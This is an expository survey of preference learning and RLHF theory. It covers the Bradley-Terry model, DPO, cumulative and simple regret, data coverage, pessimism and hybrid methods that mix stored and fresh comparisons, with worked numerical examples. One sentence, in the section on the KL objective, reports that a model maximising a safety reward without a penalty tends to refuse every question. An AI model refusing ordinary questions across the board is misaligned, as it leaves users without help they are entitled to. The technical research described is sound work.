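# Combining stored and fresh preference comparisons in bandits and reinforcement learning from human feedback

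## What is being combined, and how is success measured?

Suppose a language model developer has 50,000 old comparisons, in each of which a person read two model answers to the same question and marked the better one. The developer can afford another 2,000 comparisons and this time can choose which answers the raters see. Given the old comparisons, which answers should the raters compare, and how much better will a model trained on both sets be than one trained on either set alone?

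These problems belong to preference learning, the part of machine learning in which a system infers what people want from their choices between options. Its best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Much of the theory covers two cases. An offline learner has only stored comparisons, a fixed set of option pairs with recorded preferences that someone gathered before learning started. An online learner starts with no data and collects feedback on options it picks itself. The developer's situation falls between these cases and suits a hybrid learner, which uses stored comparisons together with fresh feedback on options it picks.

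The appeal of reusing stored comparisons is mostly economic. In *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain that large labelled sets already exist and cost little to reuse, while fresh labels need annotators on call and a model that the developer keeps updating and redeploying. But a stored set contains only the comparisons that someone happened to collect.

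### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison gives one bit: the first option or the second. To get from many such bits to a judgement about options, almost all the work in this area assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a rater prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

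The symbol $\succ$ stands for "beats" and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, it wins about 73% of the time. A difference of 2 raises this to 88%, and a difference of 0.1 lowers it to 52.5%.

Small differences therefore take many comparisons to detect. Distinguishing 52.5% from 50% at two standard errors takes about 1,600 comparisons of the same pair, which is four-fifths of the developer's new budget. A difference of 1 can be detected with about twenty.

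Only the difference enters the formula. Rewards of 5 and 4 produce the same 73% as 1 and 0, so no number of comparisons can reveal the level of a reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show that this costs the learner nothing for its purpose: two reward functions that differ by an amount depending only on the prompt produce the same preferences, and also the same best policy. (A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response in each situation; a language model is one.)

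Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, note that the model excludes circular preferences, where people choose A over B, B over C and C over A. The range of rewards that a paper allows also limits how strong a preference can be. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, put all rewards between 0 and 1, so under their assumptions an answer with the highest possible reward beats one with the lowest only 73% of the time.

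### Bandits, duels and trajectories

The multi-armed bandit is the simplest problem in which a learner chooses what to learn about. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) describes a version with $K$ options, or "arms", each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. In each round the learner pulls one arm and sees one random reward from that arm only, so it must sometimes try arms that look poor. In a contextual bandit, the learner is given a situation, such as a prompt, before each choice, and the best arm may depend on the situation.

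In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two arms and sees only which one wins. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys methods for this problem and sorts them mainly by what they assume about how preferences are generated. The Bradley-Terry model is a common assumption. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) maps the contextual version onto language models, with the prompt as the context, the two responses as the arms, and the human annotators as the environment that returns a winner.

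Some tasks take many steps, such as a robot crossing a room or a user talking to an assistant for ten turns. Reinforcement learning describes these tasks with states, actions and transitions (the rule for which state follows which action). A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions from start to finish. When a rater watches two trajectories and picks one, the learner still gets a single bit, now for perhaps a hundred decisions, and that bit doesn't identify which decisions led to the preference.

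*Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) makes the problem tractable by assuming that the learner knows how to summarise any trajectory as a list of $d$ numbers, and that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The $d$ weights are the only unknowns in the preference model, but the learner may also have to estimate the transitions.

A language model fits either description. Song and colleagues treat the whole response as one action, which gives a contextual bandit with an enormous number of arms. Bose and colleagues treat each token (a word or piece of a word) as an action and the text so far as the state. The transitions are then trivial, because the next state is the current text plus the chosen token. A theorem about robots whose guarantee is weaker because the transitions are unknown may therefore be needlessly pessimistic for text.

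### The objective for language models

Rafailov and colleagues describe the usual RLHF pipeline in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a model on good examples. They then collect comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them, choosing the reward function under which the recorded preferences are most likely. Finally they train the policy to score well on that reward model, with a penalty for drifting from where it started. The last stage maximises

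$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model at the end of the first stage. During training, the learned reward model replaces $r$. The first inner term is the average reward of the policy's own answers. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over answers that $\pi$ produces. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight $\beta$ is the KL strength.

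The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety. Xiong and colleagues note, for example, that a model maximising a safety reward with no penalty tends to refuse every question.

The maximiser has an exact form, in which $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

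If two answers are equally likely under the reference and have rewards 1 and 0, the best policy gives the better answer 73% of the time at $\beta=1$, 88% at $\beta=0.5$, and more than 99.99% at $\beta=0.1$. An answer with probability zero under the reference keeps probability zero, whatever its reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses that formula to skip the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solve it for the reward, which gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)+\beta\log Z(x)$. They put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Because only differences count there, the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is a loss that the policy can minimise directly on the store $\mathcal{D}$:

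$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma\big(s_\pi(x_i,w_i)-s_\pi(x_i,l_i)\big),\qquad s_\pi(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The store holds $N$ comparisons. In comparison $i$, the prompt is $x_i$, the answer the rater preferred is $w_i$ and the other answer is $l_i$. The term $s_\pi$ is the reward that the policy implies for an answer, up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Before training, the ratio inside $s_\pi$ equals 1 for both answers, so the model's implied chance of the recorded outcome is one half and the loss is about 0.69. If training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's, then with $\beta=0.1$ the implied chance rises to 53.5% and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on its parameters.

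DPO computes this loss only from stored answers and never samples answers from the policy, whereas the penalty in $J$ is an average over the policy's own answers. The two procedures lead to the same policy if the fit is exact for every possible answer, but a finite store does not guarantee such a fit.

Notation varies across the original papers. Xiong and colleagues write $\eta$ for the KL strength, and some papers use $\beta$ for a rater's sharpness, meaning how consistently the rater follows their own scores.

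### Cumulative and simple regret

Regret is the reward that a learner loses by not choosing the best option. In a dueling bandit with best option $a^*$, where the learner shows the pair $a_t, a_t'$ in round $t$, the cumulative regret over $T$ rounds is usually

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[r(a^*)-\tfrac{1}{2}\big(r(a_t)+r(a_t')\big)\Big]$$

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) gives this average form and also a weak form, which counts only the regret of the better of the two options. Simple regret, or the suboptimality gap, depends only on the option $\hat a$ that the learner recommends after the last round, and equals $r(a^*)-r(\hat a)$. For a policy $\hat\pi$, the gap is $J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)$, where $J$ may or may not include the KL penalty.

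Cumulative regret and simple regret can rank learners in opposite orders. Suppose there are three answers with rewards A = 2, B = 1.8 and C = 0, and 2,000 rounds. One learner settles on B at once and compares it with itself every round, which teaches it nothing. It loses 0.2 a round, so its cumulative regret is 400 and its simple regret is 0.2. Another learner divides its rounds evenly among the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C. The regret per round is 0.1, 1.0 and 1.1 for those pairs, so its cumulative regret is about 1,467. But with 667 direct comparisons of A and B, it identifies A as the better answer more than 99% of the time, so its simple regret is close to zero.

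The first learner is a caricature, since its regret grows in step with the number of rounds and no respectable bandit algorithm allows that. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a tension remains among good algorithms. One direction is easy: a learner that recommends each arm as often as it pulled it has an expected simple regret equal to its expected cumulative regret divided by the number of rounds. In the other direction, suppose an algorithm guarantees that its expected cumulative regret after $n$ rounds grows no faster than some function $\varepsilon(n)$. Then for any set of three or more distinct yes-or-no arms, none of which pays off every time, some ordering of the arms forces an expected simple regret of at least

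$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)}$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best and $D$ is a constant. The best cumulative algorithms achieve $\varepsilon(n)=\ln n$, and the bound then shrinks only like a power of $n$. Plain even-handed sampling of all arms brings simple regret down exponentially fast. The reason is that a low cumulative regret allows few pulls of the poor arms, so the learner never becomes quite sure that they are poor. The result concerns the long run. For small or moderate $n$, the same authors find that algorithms built for low cumulative regret can still come out ahead on simple regret. It is also a theorem about numerical rewards from single arms, so for duels it is a guide and no more.

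The right measure depends on who is affected by a bad option. Bubeck and colleagues contrast a drug trial on severely ill patients, where every wrong treatment matters, with tests of a cosmetic cream, where only the product that is eventually sold matters. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. A service that asks its live users to choose between two answers has to keep both answers good, so cumulative regret applies. A developer who pays annotators can show them bad answers if that improves the final model. The developer who can collect 2,000 comparisons is in the second position and should use simple regret, or sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to bring simple regret below a chosen level.

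A Bayesian regret bound holds on average over reward functions drawn from a prior, while other bounds hold with high probability for each reward function in a class. An algorithm with small Bayesian regret can still perform badly on a reward function that is unlikely under the prior.

### Coverage

Suppose all 50,000 stored comparisons set A against B, because C comes from a newer model. With the rewards above, the stored data determine the difference between A and B to within about 0.02. They give no information about C, since they are equally likely whether its reward is 5 or −5, and another 50,000 comparisons of A and B would not change that. If the developer uses the 2,000 new comparisons to compare A with C, they determine that difference to within about 0.14.

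The store here lacks coverage, which is how well the stored pairs test the options that a given policy would choose. (Much of the literature calls this "concentrability".) Song and colleagues measure it by the largest value of the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\mu(y\mid x)$, where $\mu$ is the distribution of answers in the store, so lower values mean better coverage. In the example, $\mu$ puts half its weight on A and half on B, so a policy that always answers A has a ratio of 2. A policy that answers C even 1% of the time has an infinite ratio. If C had made up 1% of the stored answers, a policy that always chose C would have a ratio of 100, which is finite but high enough that the average error across the store could be small even if the error on C were large.

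Coverage therefore depends on both the store and the policy. The same 50,000 comparisons cover the always-A policy well but do not cover the always-C policy at all, and it is unknown in advance which of the two the learner should choose.

With stored comparisons, unlike numerical rewards, the learner may be unable to rank two answers even when both appear often. Suppose the stored data compare answer A only with B and answer C only with D. No chain of comparisons links A to C, so the learner cannot tell which is better. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) therefore defines its coverage coefficient for a pair of policies, one for each side of the stored comparisons.

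### Settings that share the name "hybrid"

Researchers use "hybrid" for arrangements that differ in what the learner stores and what it collects. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HPO), by Bose and colleagues, adds fresh comparisons to stored ones. PSPL (posterior sampling for preference learning), by Agnihotri and colleagues, does the same with comparisons of trajectories. An earlier method from some of the same researchers, warmPref-PS, starts from stored comparisons and then receives numerical scores. In *Online Bandit Learning with Offline Preference Data for Improved RLHF*, Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues (2024) envision these scores coming from an automatic rater or a single user whose tastes differ from the crowd's.

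Song and colleagues' method, called HyPO here, is also named Hybrid Preference Optimization. Its fresh data are unlabeled samples from the model. Bose and colleagues note the shared name and call the other approach very different from theirs. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) proposes BRIDGE, in which the stored data are an expert's demonstrations, not comparisons.

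| Stored data | Fresh data | Method | Source | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Comparisons | HPO | Bose and colleagues | Gap of the final policy, with KL penalty |
| Comparisons | Comparisons | PSPL | Agnihotri and colleagues | Simple regret, Bayesian |
| Comparisons | Numerical scores | warmPref-PS | Agnihotri and colleagues | Cumulative regret, Bayesian |
| Comparisons | Unlabelled samples | HyPO | Song and colleagues | Gap of the final policy, with KL penalty |
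| Expert demonstrations | Comparisons | BRIDGE | Macuglia and colleagues | Cumulative regret |

A result for one row needs a separate argument before it applies to another, because the fresh data carry different information. A score measures the reward level of a single option, while a comparison gives information only about the difference between two. When two options have nearly equal reward, a score with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 gives about as much information about the difference as one comparison, and a score with half that noise gives as much as four. Comparisons are less informative when the rewards are further apart. At a difference of 4, the better option wins 98% of the time, and each comparison gives about a fourteenth of the information it would give near a tie. Macuglia and colleagues track this loss with a constant, $\kappa$, that has no counterpart in a problem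 with plain numerical scores. A regret bound for warmPref-PS is therefore little guide to what the developer's 2,000 comparisons would achieve.

Unlabelled samples differ even more from fresh comparisons, because they contain no information about rewards. HyPO uses them to estimate how far the model has drifted from the reference policy. This can stop the model from drifting towards answer C in the example, but it can't show that C was the best answer. If HyPO beats DPO, the improvement comes from better control of the KL penalty, so the result doesn't measure the value of new human labels.

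BRIDGE differs in that its stored data are demonstrations. Macuglia and colleagues assume that these come from the optimal policy, and their regret bound falls to zero as the number of demonstrations grows. Stored comparisons need not include optimal behavior, since a rater can compare two bad options. The type of fresh feedback also affects the conclusion. Macuglia and colleagues cite an earlier theorem in which pre-training on non-expert data brought no statistical gain when the fresh feedback was the true reward, and they contrast it with their own positive result for expert data and fresh comparisons.

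Even HPO and PSPL, which share a row type, address somewhat different problems. HPO assumes that all labels, old and new, follow one Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and it scores the final policy with the KL penalty included. PSPL scores the policy on reward alone, averages over a prior, and allows for a rater who knows the true reward only imperfectly. If a developer's 50,000 old labels came from careless raters, PSPL's assumptions would allow for that but HPO's would not.

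## What can a fixed set of comparisons establish by itself?

The developer's 50,000 old comparisons determine some reward differences and give no information about others. The distinction is easiest to see when the reward is linear. In that case, the learner describes each answer by a list of $d$ known numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,y)=\theta^\top\phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights $\theta$. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, note that for a language model the features are usually the output of the pretrained network with its last layer removed.

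### Estimating rewards from stored pairs

Write $z_i=\phi(x_i,y_i)-\phi(x_i,y_i')$ for the difference between the features of the two answers in comparison $i$. Under the Bradley-Terry model the first answer wins with probability $\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$, so finding the most likely weights is a logistic regression on the differences. Its precision depends on the matrix

$$\Lambda=c\,I+\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i z_i^\top$$

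where $c$ is a small positive constant that makes $\Lambda$ invertible. Xiong and colleagues use this form, while Zhu and colleagues divide the sum by $n$. The uncertainty about a reward difference $\theta^\top v$ is proportional to $\|v\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}=\sqrt{v^\top\Lambda^{-1}v}$. If the two answers are nearly tied, the standard error is about twice this number.

Zhu and colleagues prove a finite-sample version. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in any difference $\theta^\top v$ is at most $w\,\|v\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$. The width $w$ grows like $\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}$, with a multiplier that is exponential in the range of rewards. It also contains a term $\sqrt{c}\,B$, where $B$ is the largest length the learner allows for $\theta$.

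Take answers A, B and C again, with rewards 2, 1.8 and 0, and suppose that two features matter: whether the answer uses plain language and whether it includes an example. A has both, so its features are (1, 1). B is plain but has no example, (1, 0), and C has neither, (0, 0). The true weights are then 1.8 for plain language and 0.2 for an example. Each of the 50,000 comparisons sets A against B and has $z=(0,1)$, which gives

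$$\Lambda=\begin{pmatrix} c & 0\\ 0 & c+50{,}000\end{pmatrix}$$

The data determine the weight on examples to within about 0.02. They don't constrain the weight on plain language at all, because no rater compared a plain answer with a technical one. In that direction, $\|v\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$ equals $1/\sqrt{c}$ no matter how many times raters compare A with B. Multiplying by $w$ gives an error margin at least on the order of $B$, the full range the learner initially allowed.

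If raters now compare B with C 2,000 times, the first diagonal entry rises to about 2,000 and the margin on the first weight falls to about 0.13. Because the answers share features, the learner can then estimate the difference between A and C about equally well, although nobody compared those two. In a plain bandit, where every arm has its own feature, $\Lambda$ without the constant is the Laplacian matrix of a graph that joins two arms whenever raters compared them. Zhu and colleagues point out that the learner can then estimate every difference as long as the graph is connected. This is the exact form of the earlier requirement that a chain of comparisons link any two answers.

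Uncertainty also has to be measured relative to a reference point. With only the A–B comparisons, the reward of A by itself is very uncertain, because its feature vector (1, 1) has a component in a direction the comparisons didn't test, but its reward relative to B is known almost exactly. The analysis therefore subtracts a reference vector $\nu$ from all features. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data, and Xiong and colleagues typically use the average features of an available policy, such as the starting model.

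### Coverage of one policy and of all policies

A learner does not need every weight in $\theta$, only enough to find a good policy. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, assume that the reference policy generated the stored answers and define the coverage coefficient of a policy as

$$\mathcal{C}^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

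This averages the ratio whose maximum was the earlier measure of coverage. A method has a single-policy guarantee if the number of comparisons it needs to match a policy $\pi$ grows with $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ for that policy alone. It has only an all-policy guarantee if the number grows with the largest coefficient among all the policies the learner might have chosen.

In the earlier example where C makes up 1% of the stored answers, a single-policy guarantee for always answering A depends on a coefficient of about 2. An all-policy guarantee depends on C's coefficient of 100, even though C is a bad answer that a learner should not choose. In the linear case, the counterpart of $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ is $\|\bar\phi(\pi)-\nu\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$, where $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average feature vector of the answers that $\pi$ gives.

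### How pessimism removes the need to cover everything

Bad answers that are rarely tested sometimes look good by luck. Suppose the store holds 50,000 comparisons of A with B and one of A with C. C has a 12% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the most likely reward for C is the highest value the learner allows, and a learner that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward will choose C and lose 2 units of reward. Its average loss is about 0.24, and a million more comparisons of A with B would not reduce it.

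Zhu and colleagues prove that this can happen with linear rewards. In their four-action problem, the policy that is best under the most likely weights has an expected gap of at least 0.1 for every sample size above one. A pessimistic learner, which ranks options by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data, has a gap that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the same problem. In the example above, an answer 2.9 worse than A would still beat it in one comparison in twenty, so a single win for C does not rule out a difference that large at the 95% level. The pessimistic learner therefore stays with A.

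An identity from Xiong and colleagues explains why this is enough. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective for an estimated reward $\hat r$, and let $\pi$ be any policy to compare it with. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r-\hat r]+\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r-r]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)\big]$$

The first term is the estimation error on the answers of $\pi$. The second is the error on the answers of $\hat\pi$, which is more dangerous because the learner picked $\hat\pi$ for its high estimate. Without pessimism, the only general way to keep the second term small is to have data on every policy the learner could have picked. If $\hat r$ is a lower bound on $r$, the second term cannot be positive. That leaves the error on $\pi$, so the store only has to cover $\pi$.

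Xiong and colleagues offer two ways to do this. One subtracts a penalty from the value of a whole policy, and with high probability its output satisfies

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2w\,\big\|\bar\phi(\pi)-\nu\big\|_{\Lambda^{-1}}$$

for any comparison policy $\pi$ in the class. If $\nu$ is the average feature vector of the reference policy, putting $\pi=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ makes the right-hand side zero. The learned policy is then at least as good as the reference, however poor the stored data. The other way subtracts a penalty from the reward of each answer separately. Its bound is looser, because uncertainties that would cancel in the average now add up, but a developer can pass the penalised reward straight to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

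A pessimistic learner can miss an untested answer that is actually good. If the true reward of C were 5, the learner would still answer A, and the theorem would still hold, because its guarantee is only relative to policies that the store covers. No other method can do much better on the same data in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues show that once $n$ is large enough, every method has a worst-case gap of at least a constant times $K\sqrt{d/n}$ on problems where the coverage norm, computed with their averaged matrix, is at most $K$. Their pessimistic method matches this up to a constant factor. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) derives another lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for any purely offline preference method, including DPO. That bound depends on the coverage of the model that wrote the stored answers, so a developer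 who reuses comparisons collected from someone else's model is limited by what that model's answers cover.

### Why DPO needs global coverage

DPO as defined earlier has no penalty for uncertainty. Song and colleagues study what coverage it needs and compare it with the usual pipeline of a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. They call the pipeline online because it samples fresh answers from the policy during training. A reward model trained on the same stored comparisons scores those answers, so neither method uses new human labels.

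Their condition for DPO is global coverage, which requires the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to be at most some number $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ for every policy and every answer. This must hold even for a policy that always gives the same answer, so every answer must have a reference probability of at least $1/C_{\mathrm{glo}}$. There are about $10^{249}$ strings of 53 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ must be at least $10^{249}$ for summaries of that length.

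Song and colleagues show that if global coverage holds and the reward implied by the DPO policy has mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on answers from the reference policy, then the gap is at most of order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The factor $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ appears because each of the two answers in a pair can be up to $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ times as likely under the policies of interest as in the stored data. The mean squared error on pairs can therefore grow by a factor of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}^2$, and its root by a factor of $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$.

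The reinforcement learning pipeline has a bound of the same form with a smaller constant. If the reward model's outputs never exceed $R'$ in absolute value, the trained policy has a KL divergence of at most $2R'/\beta$ from the reference, so the ratio only has to be bounded for policies within that limit. Song and colleagues call this condition partial coverage. It is weaker than global coverage but still has to hold for many policies at once. With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20, which allows a policy that always gives an answer with a reference probability of about two in a billion.

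#### A DPO policy at infinite distance from the reference

Song and colleagues use a problem with three answers to prove that DPO needs global coverage. The reference policy gives only the first two answers. Suppose it gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ half the time each, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The optimal policy then gives $y_1$ 73.1% of the time, $y_2$ 26.9% of the time, and $y_3$ never.

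Suppose DPO's implied reward is too low by 0.1 for both $y_1$ and $y_2$. Both probabilities shrink by a factor of $e^{-0.1}$, to 66.1% and 24.3%, and the remaining 9.5% goes to $y_3$. The KL divergence then contains the term $0.095\log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so the objective $J$ is minus infinity even if $y_3$ is an excellent answer.

This problem can't be detected from the stored comparisons, because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the implied rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$. That difference is still exactly 1, so this policy has the same loss as the optimal one. The KL penalty that motivated DPO acts only through the stored answers. Song and colleagues prove the same failure for Identity Preference Optimization, a related offline method, and conjecture that similar methods share it.

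The problem remains even when the KL divergence is finite. Huang and colleagues exclude the infinite case by convention, defining DPO so that any policy giving an answer with zero reference probability scores minus infinity. A language model also normally gives every string some positive probability. But if the reference gives $y_3$ once in a million answers, there is a 90% chance that $y_3$ is not among the 100,000 answers in the developer's 50,000 comparisons. When it is absent, a policy that gives $y_3$ 99% of the time and splits the rest 73 to 27 fits the stored data exactly as well as the optimal policy. Its KL divergence is about 13.6, a penalty far larger than the difference of 1 between the known rewards.

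The example also gives the learner no way to generalise from $y_1$ and $y_2$ to $y_3$. Song and colleagues test how much this matters in two simulations with 10,000 comparisons each. In one, 100 answers share 16 features, and raters compare only the first 50, whose features span all 16 dimensions. DPO correctly raises the probability of the best answer, even though raters never compared it. In the other, 500 answers have no shared features, and raters compare only half of them. DPO raises the average probability of the other half, even though the comparisons carry no information about those answers. Both simulations leave many answers out of the store, so the coverage ratio does not distinguish them. For language models, the useful measure is therefore probably closer to $\Lambda$ than to a count of missing strings.

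### HyPO: stored comparisons with unlabelled samples

HyPO repairs the missing penalty directly. Song and colleagues start from a constrained problem, which is to minimise the DPO loss among policies whose KL divergence is at most $2R'/\beta$, and prove that its solution needs only partial coverage. Since $R'$ is unknown in practice, they turn the constraint into a penalty with a weight $\alpha$ that the developer tunes:

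$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{HyPO}}(\pi)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]$$

Each training step goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of stored comparisons and compute the DPO loss on them.
2. Take prompts from the store and let the current model write fresh answers. Nobody labels these.
3. For each fresh answer, compute $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. The average of these numbers estimates the KL divergence.
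4. Update the model to lower the DPO loss plus $\alpha$ times the divergence. The log ratio enters the gradient as a fixed weight, so answers that have become much likelier than under the reference get the strongest downward push.

In the finite example, a model that had drifted to $y_3$ would produce it in 99 of every 100 fresh samples, each with a log ratio of 13.8. The drift would be visible in the penalty within one batch, even though no rater ever saw $y_3$.

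The main experiment uses the TL;DR summarisation dataset and two sizes of the Pythia language model. Both methods train for one pass over the same comparisons, and GPT-4 judges the summaries. The table gives means over three random seeds, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% (2.5) | 44.9 (1.3) |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% (2.4) | 27.1 (2.3) |
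| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% (0.4) | 69.0 (3.1) |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% (1.9) | 49.0 (4.2) |

KL divergence falls substantially for both models. The gain in win rate is convincing for the bigger model, but for the smaller one it is only about twice its standard error, with three runs of each method. When Song and colleagues continued training the 2.8B model for five passes, HyPO also stayed closer to the reference on held-out posts than DPO did.

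The general chat experiment used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with its last four layers fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0% for the original model, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the average score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09. The three models' averages across five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks were within half a point of each other.

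HyPO thus closes part of the gap between DPO and online methods without new human labels. It requires extra generation but no reward model. If an experiment compares a hybrid learner that collects fresh comparisons with plain DPO, some of the measured gain may come just from sampling the current model, so HyPO would be the fairer baseline.

HyPO closes only part of the gap, as its win rate on summaries remains below that of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm with a separate reward model. Song and colleagues concede that their theory may therefore miss part of the advantage of online methods, and suggest that a learned reward model may generalise better.

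### Putting pessimism into the loss

Partial coverage in the KL-ball sense is still a stronger requirement on the stored data than pessimism needs in the linear case. Song and colleagues conjecture that coverage of the optimal policy alone is not enough for KL-penalised reinforcement learning. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision example of such a failure, but its learner observes rewards directly, so the example does not establish the conjecture for comparisons. The known positive results are consistent with the conjecture. According to *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026), KL-penalised methods without pessimism have relied either on coverage of all policies or on coverage supplied by the reference policy, whereas pessimistic methods need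 coverage of only a single policy.

Huang and colleagues trace the weakness to the KL penalty, which lets the optimal policy multiply an answer's reference probability by as much as $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the highest possible reward. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, that is a factor of about 22,000. Their method, χPO, adds a penalty on the χ² divergence, which lowers the limit to the order of $1+R/\beta$, or 11 in this example. The χ² divergence is a shifted and scaled version of the coefficient $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$, so penalising it penalises poor coverage without requiring features or a matrix. In code, the developer replaces $\log z$ in the DPO loss with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and clips extreme values.

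With $n$ comparisons and a well-chosen $\beta$, the gap relative to a policy $\pi$ is at most of order $\sqrt{\mathcal{C}^{\pi}/n}$, leaving out factors for the reward range and the size of the policy class. The right $\beta$ depends on $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$, which the developer doesn't know. A $\beta$ chosen without using $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ still gives a guarantee, but $\mathcal{C}^{\pi}$ then appears outside the square root. Huang and colleagues also show that a simpler remedy, adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, loses its single-policy guarantee unless the set of policies is convex. The set of policies that a neural network can represent is not convex.

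Later work extends χPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) is a differentially private and robust variant. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds ratings to the stored comparisons and proves a single-policy bound that depends on whichever source has the smaller error.

A more practical limitation is that χPO's theory assumes the stored answers come from the reference policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, observe that this often fails. The answers in UltraFeedback, for instance, come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, and outside developers cannot see GPT-4's probabilities. Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each. It then puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale and gives each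 answer the lowest of them, so an answer that looks good in only one subset ends up unlikely.

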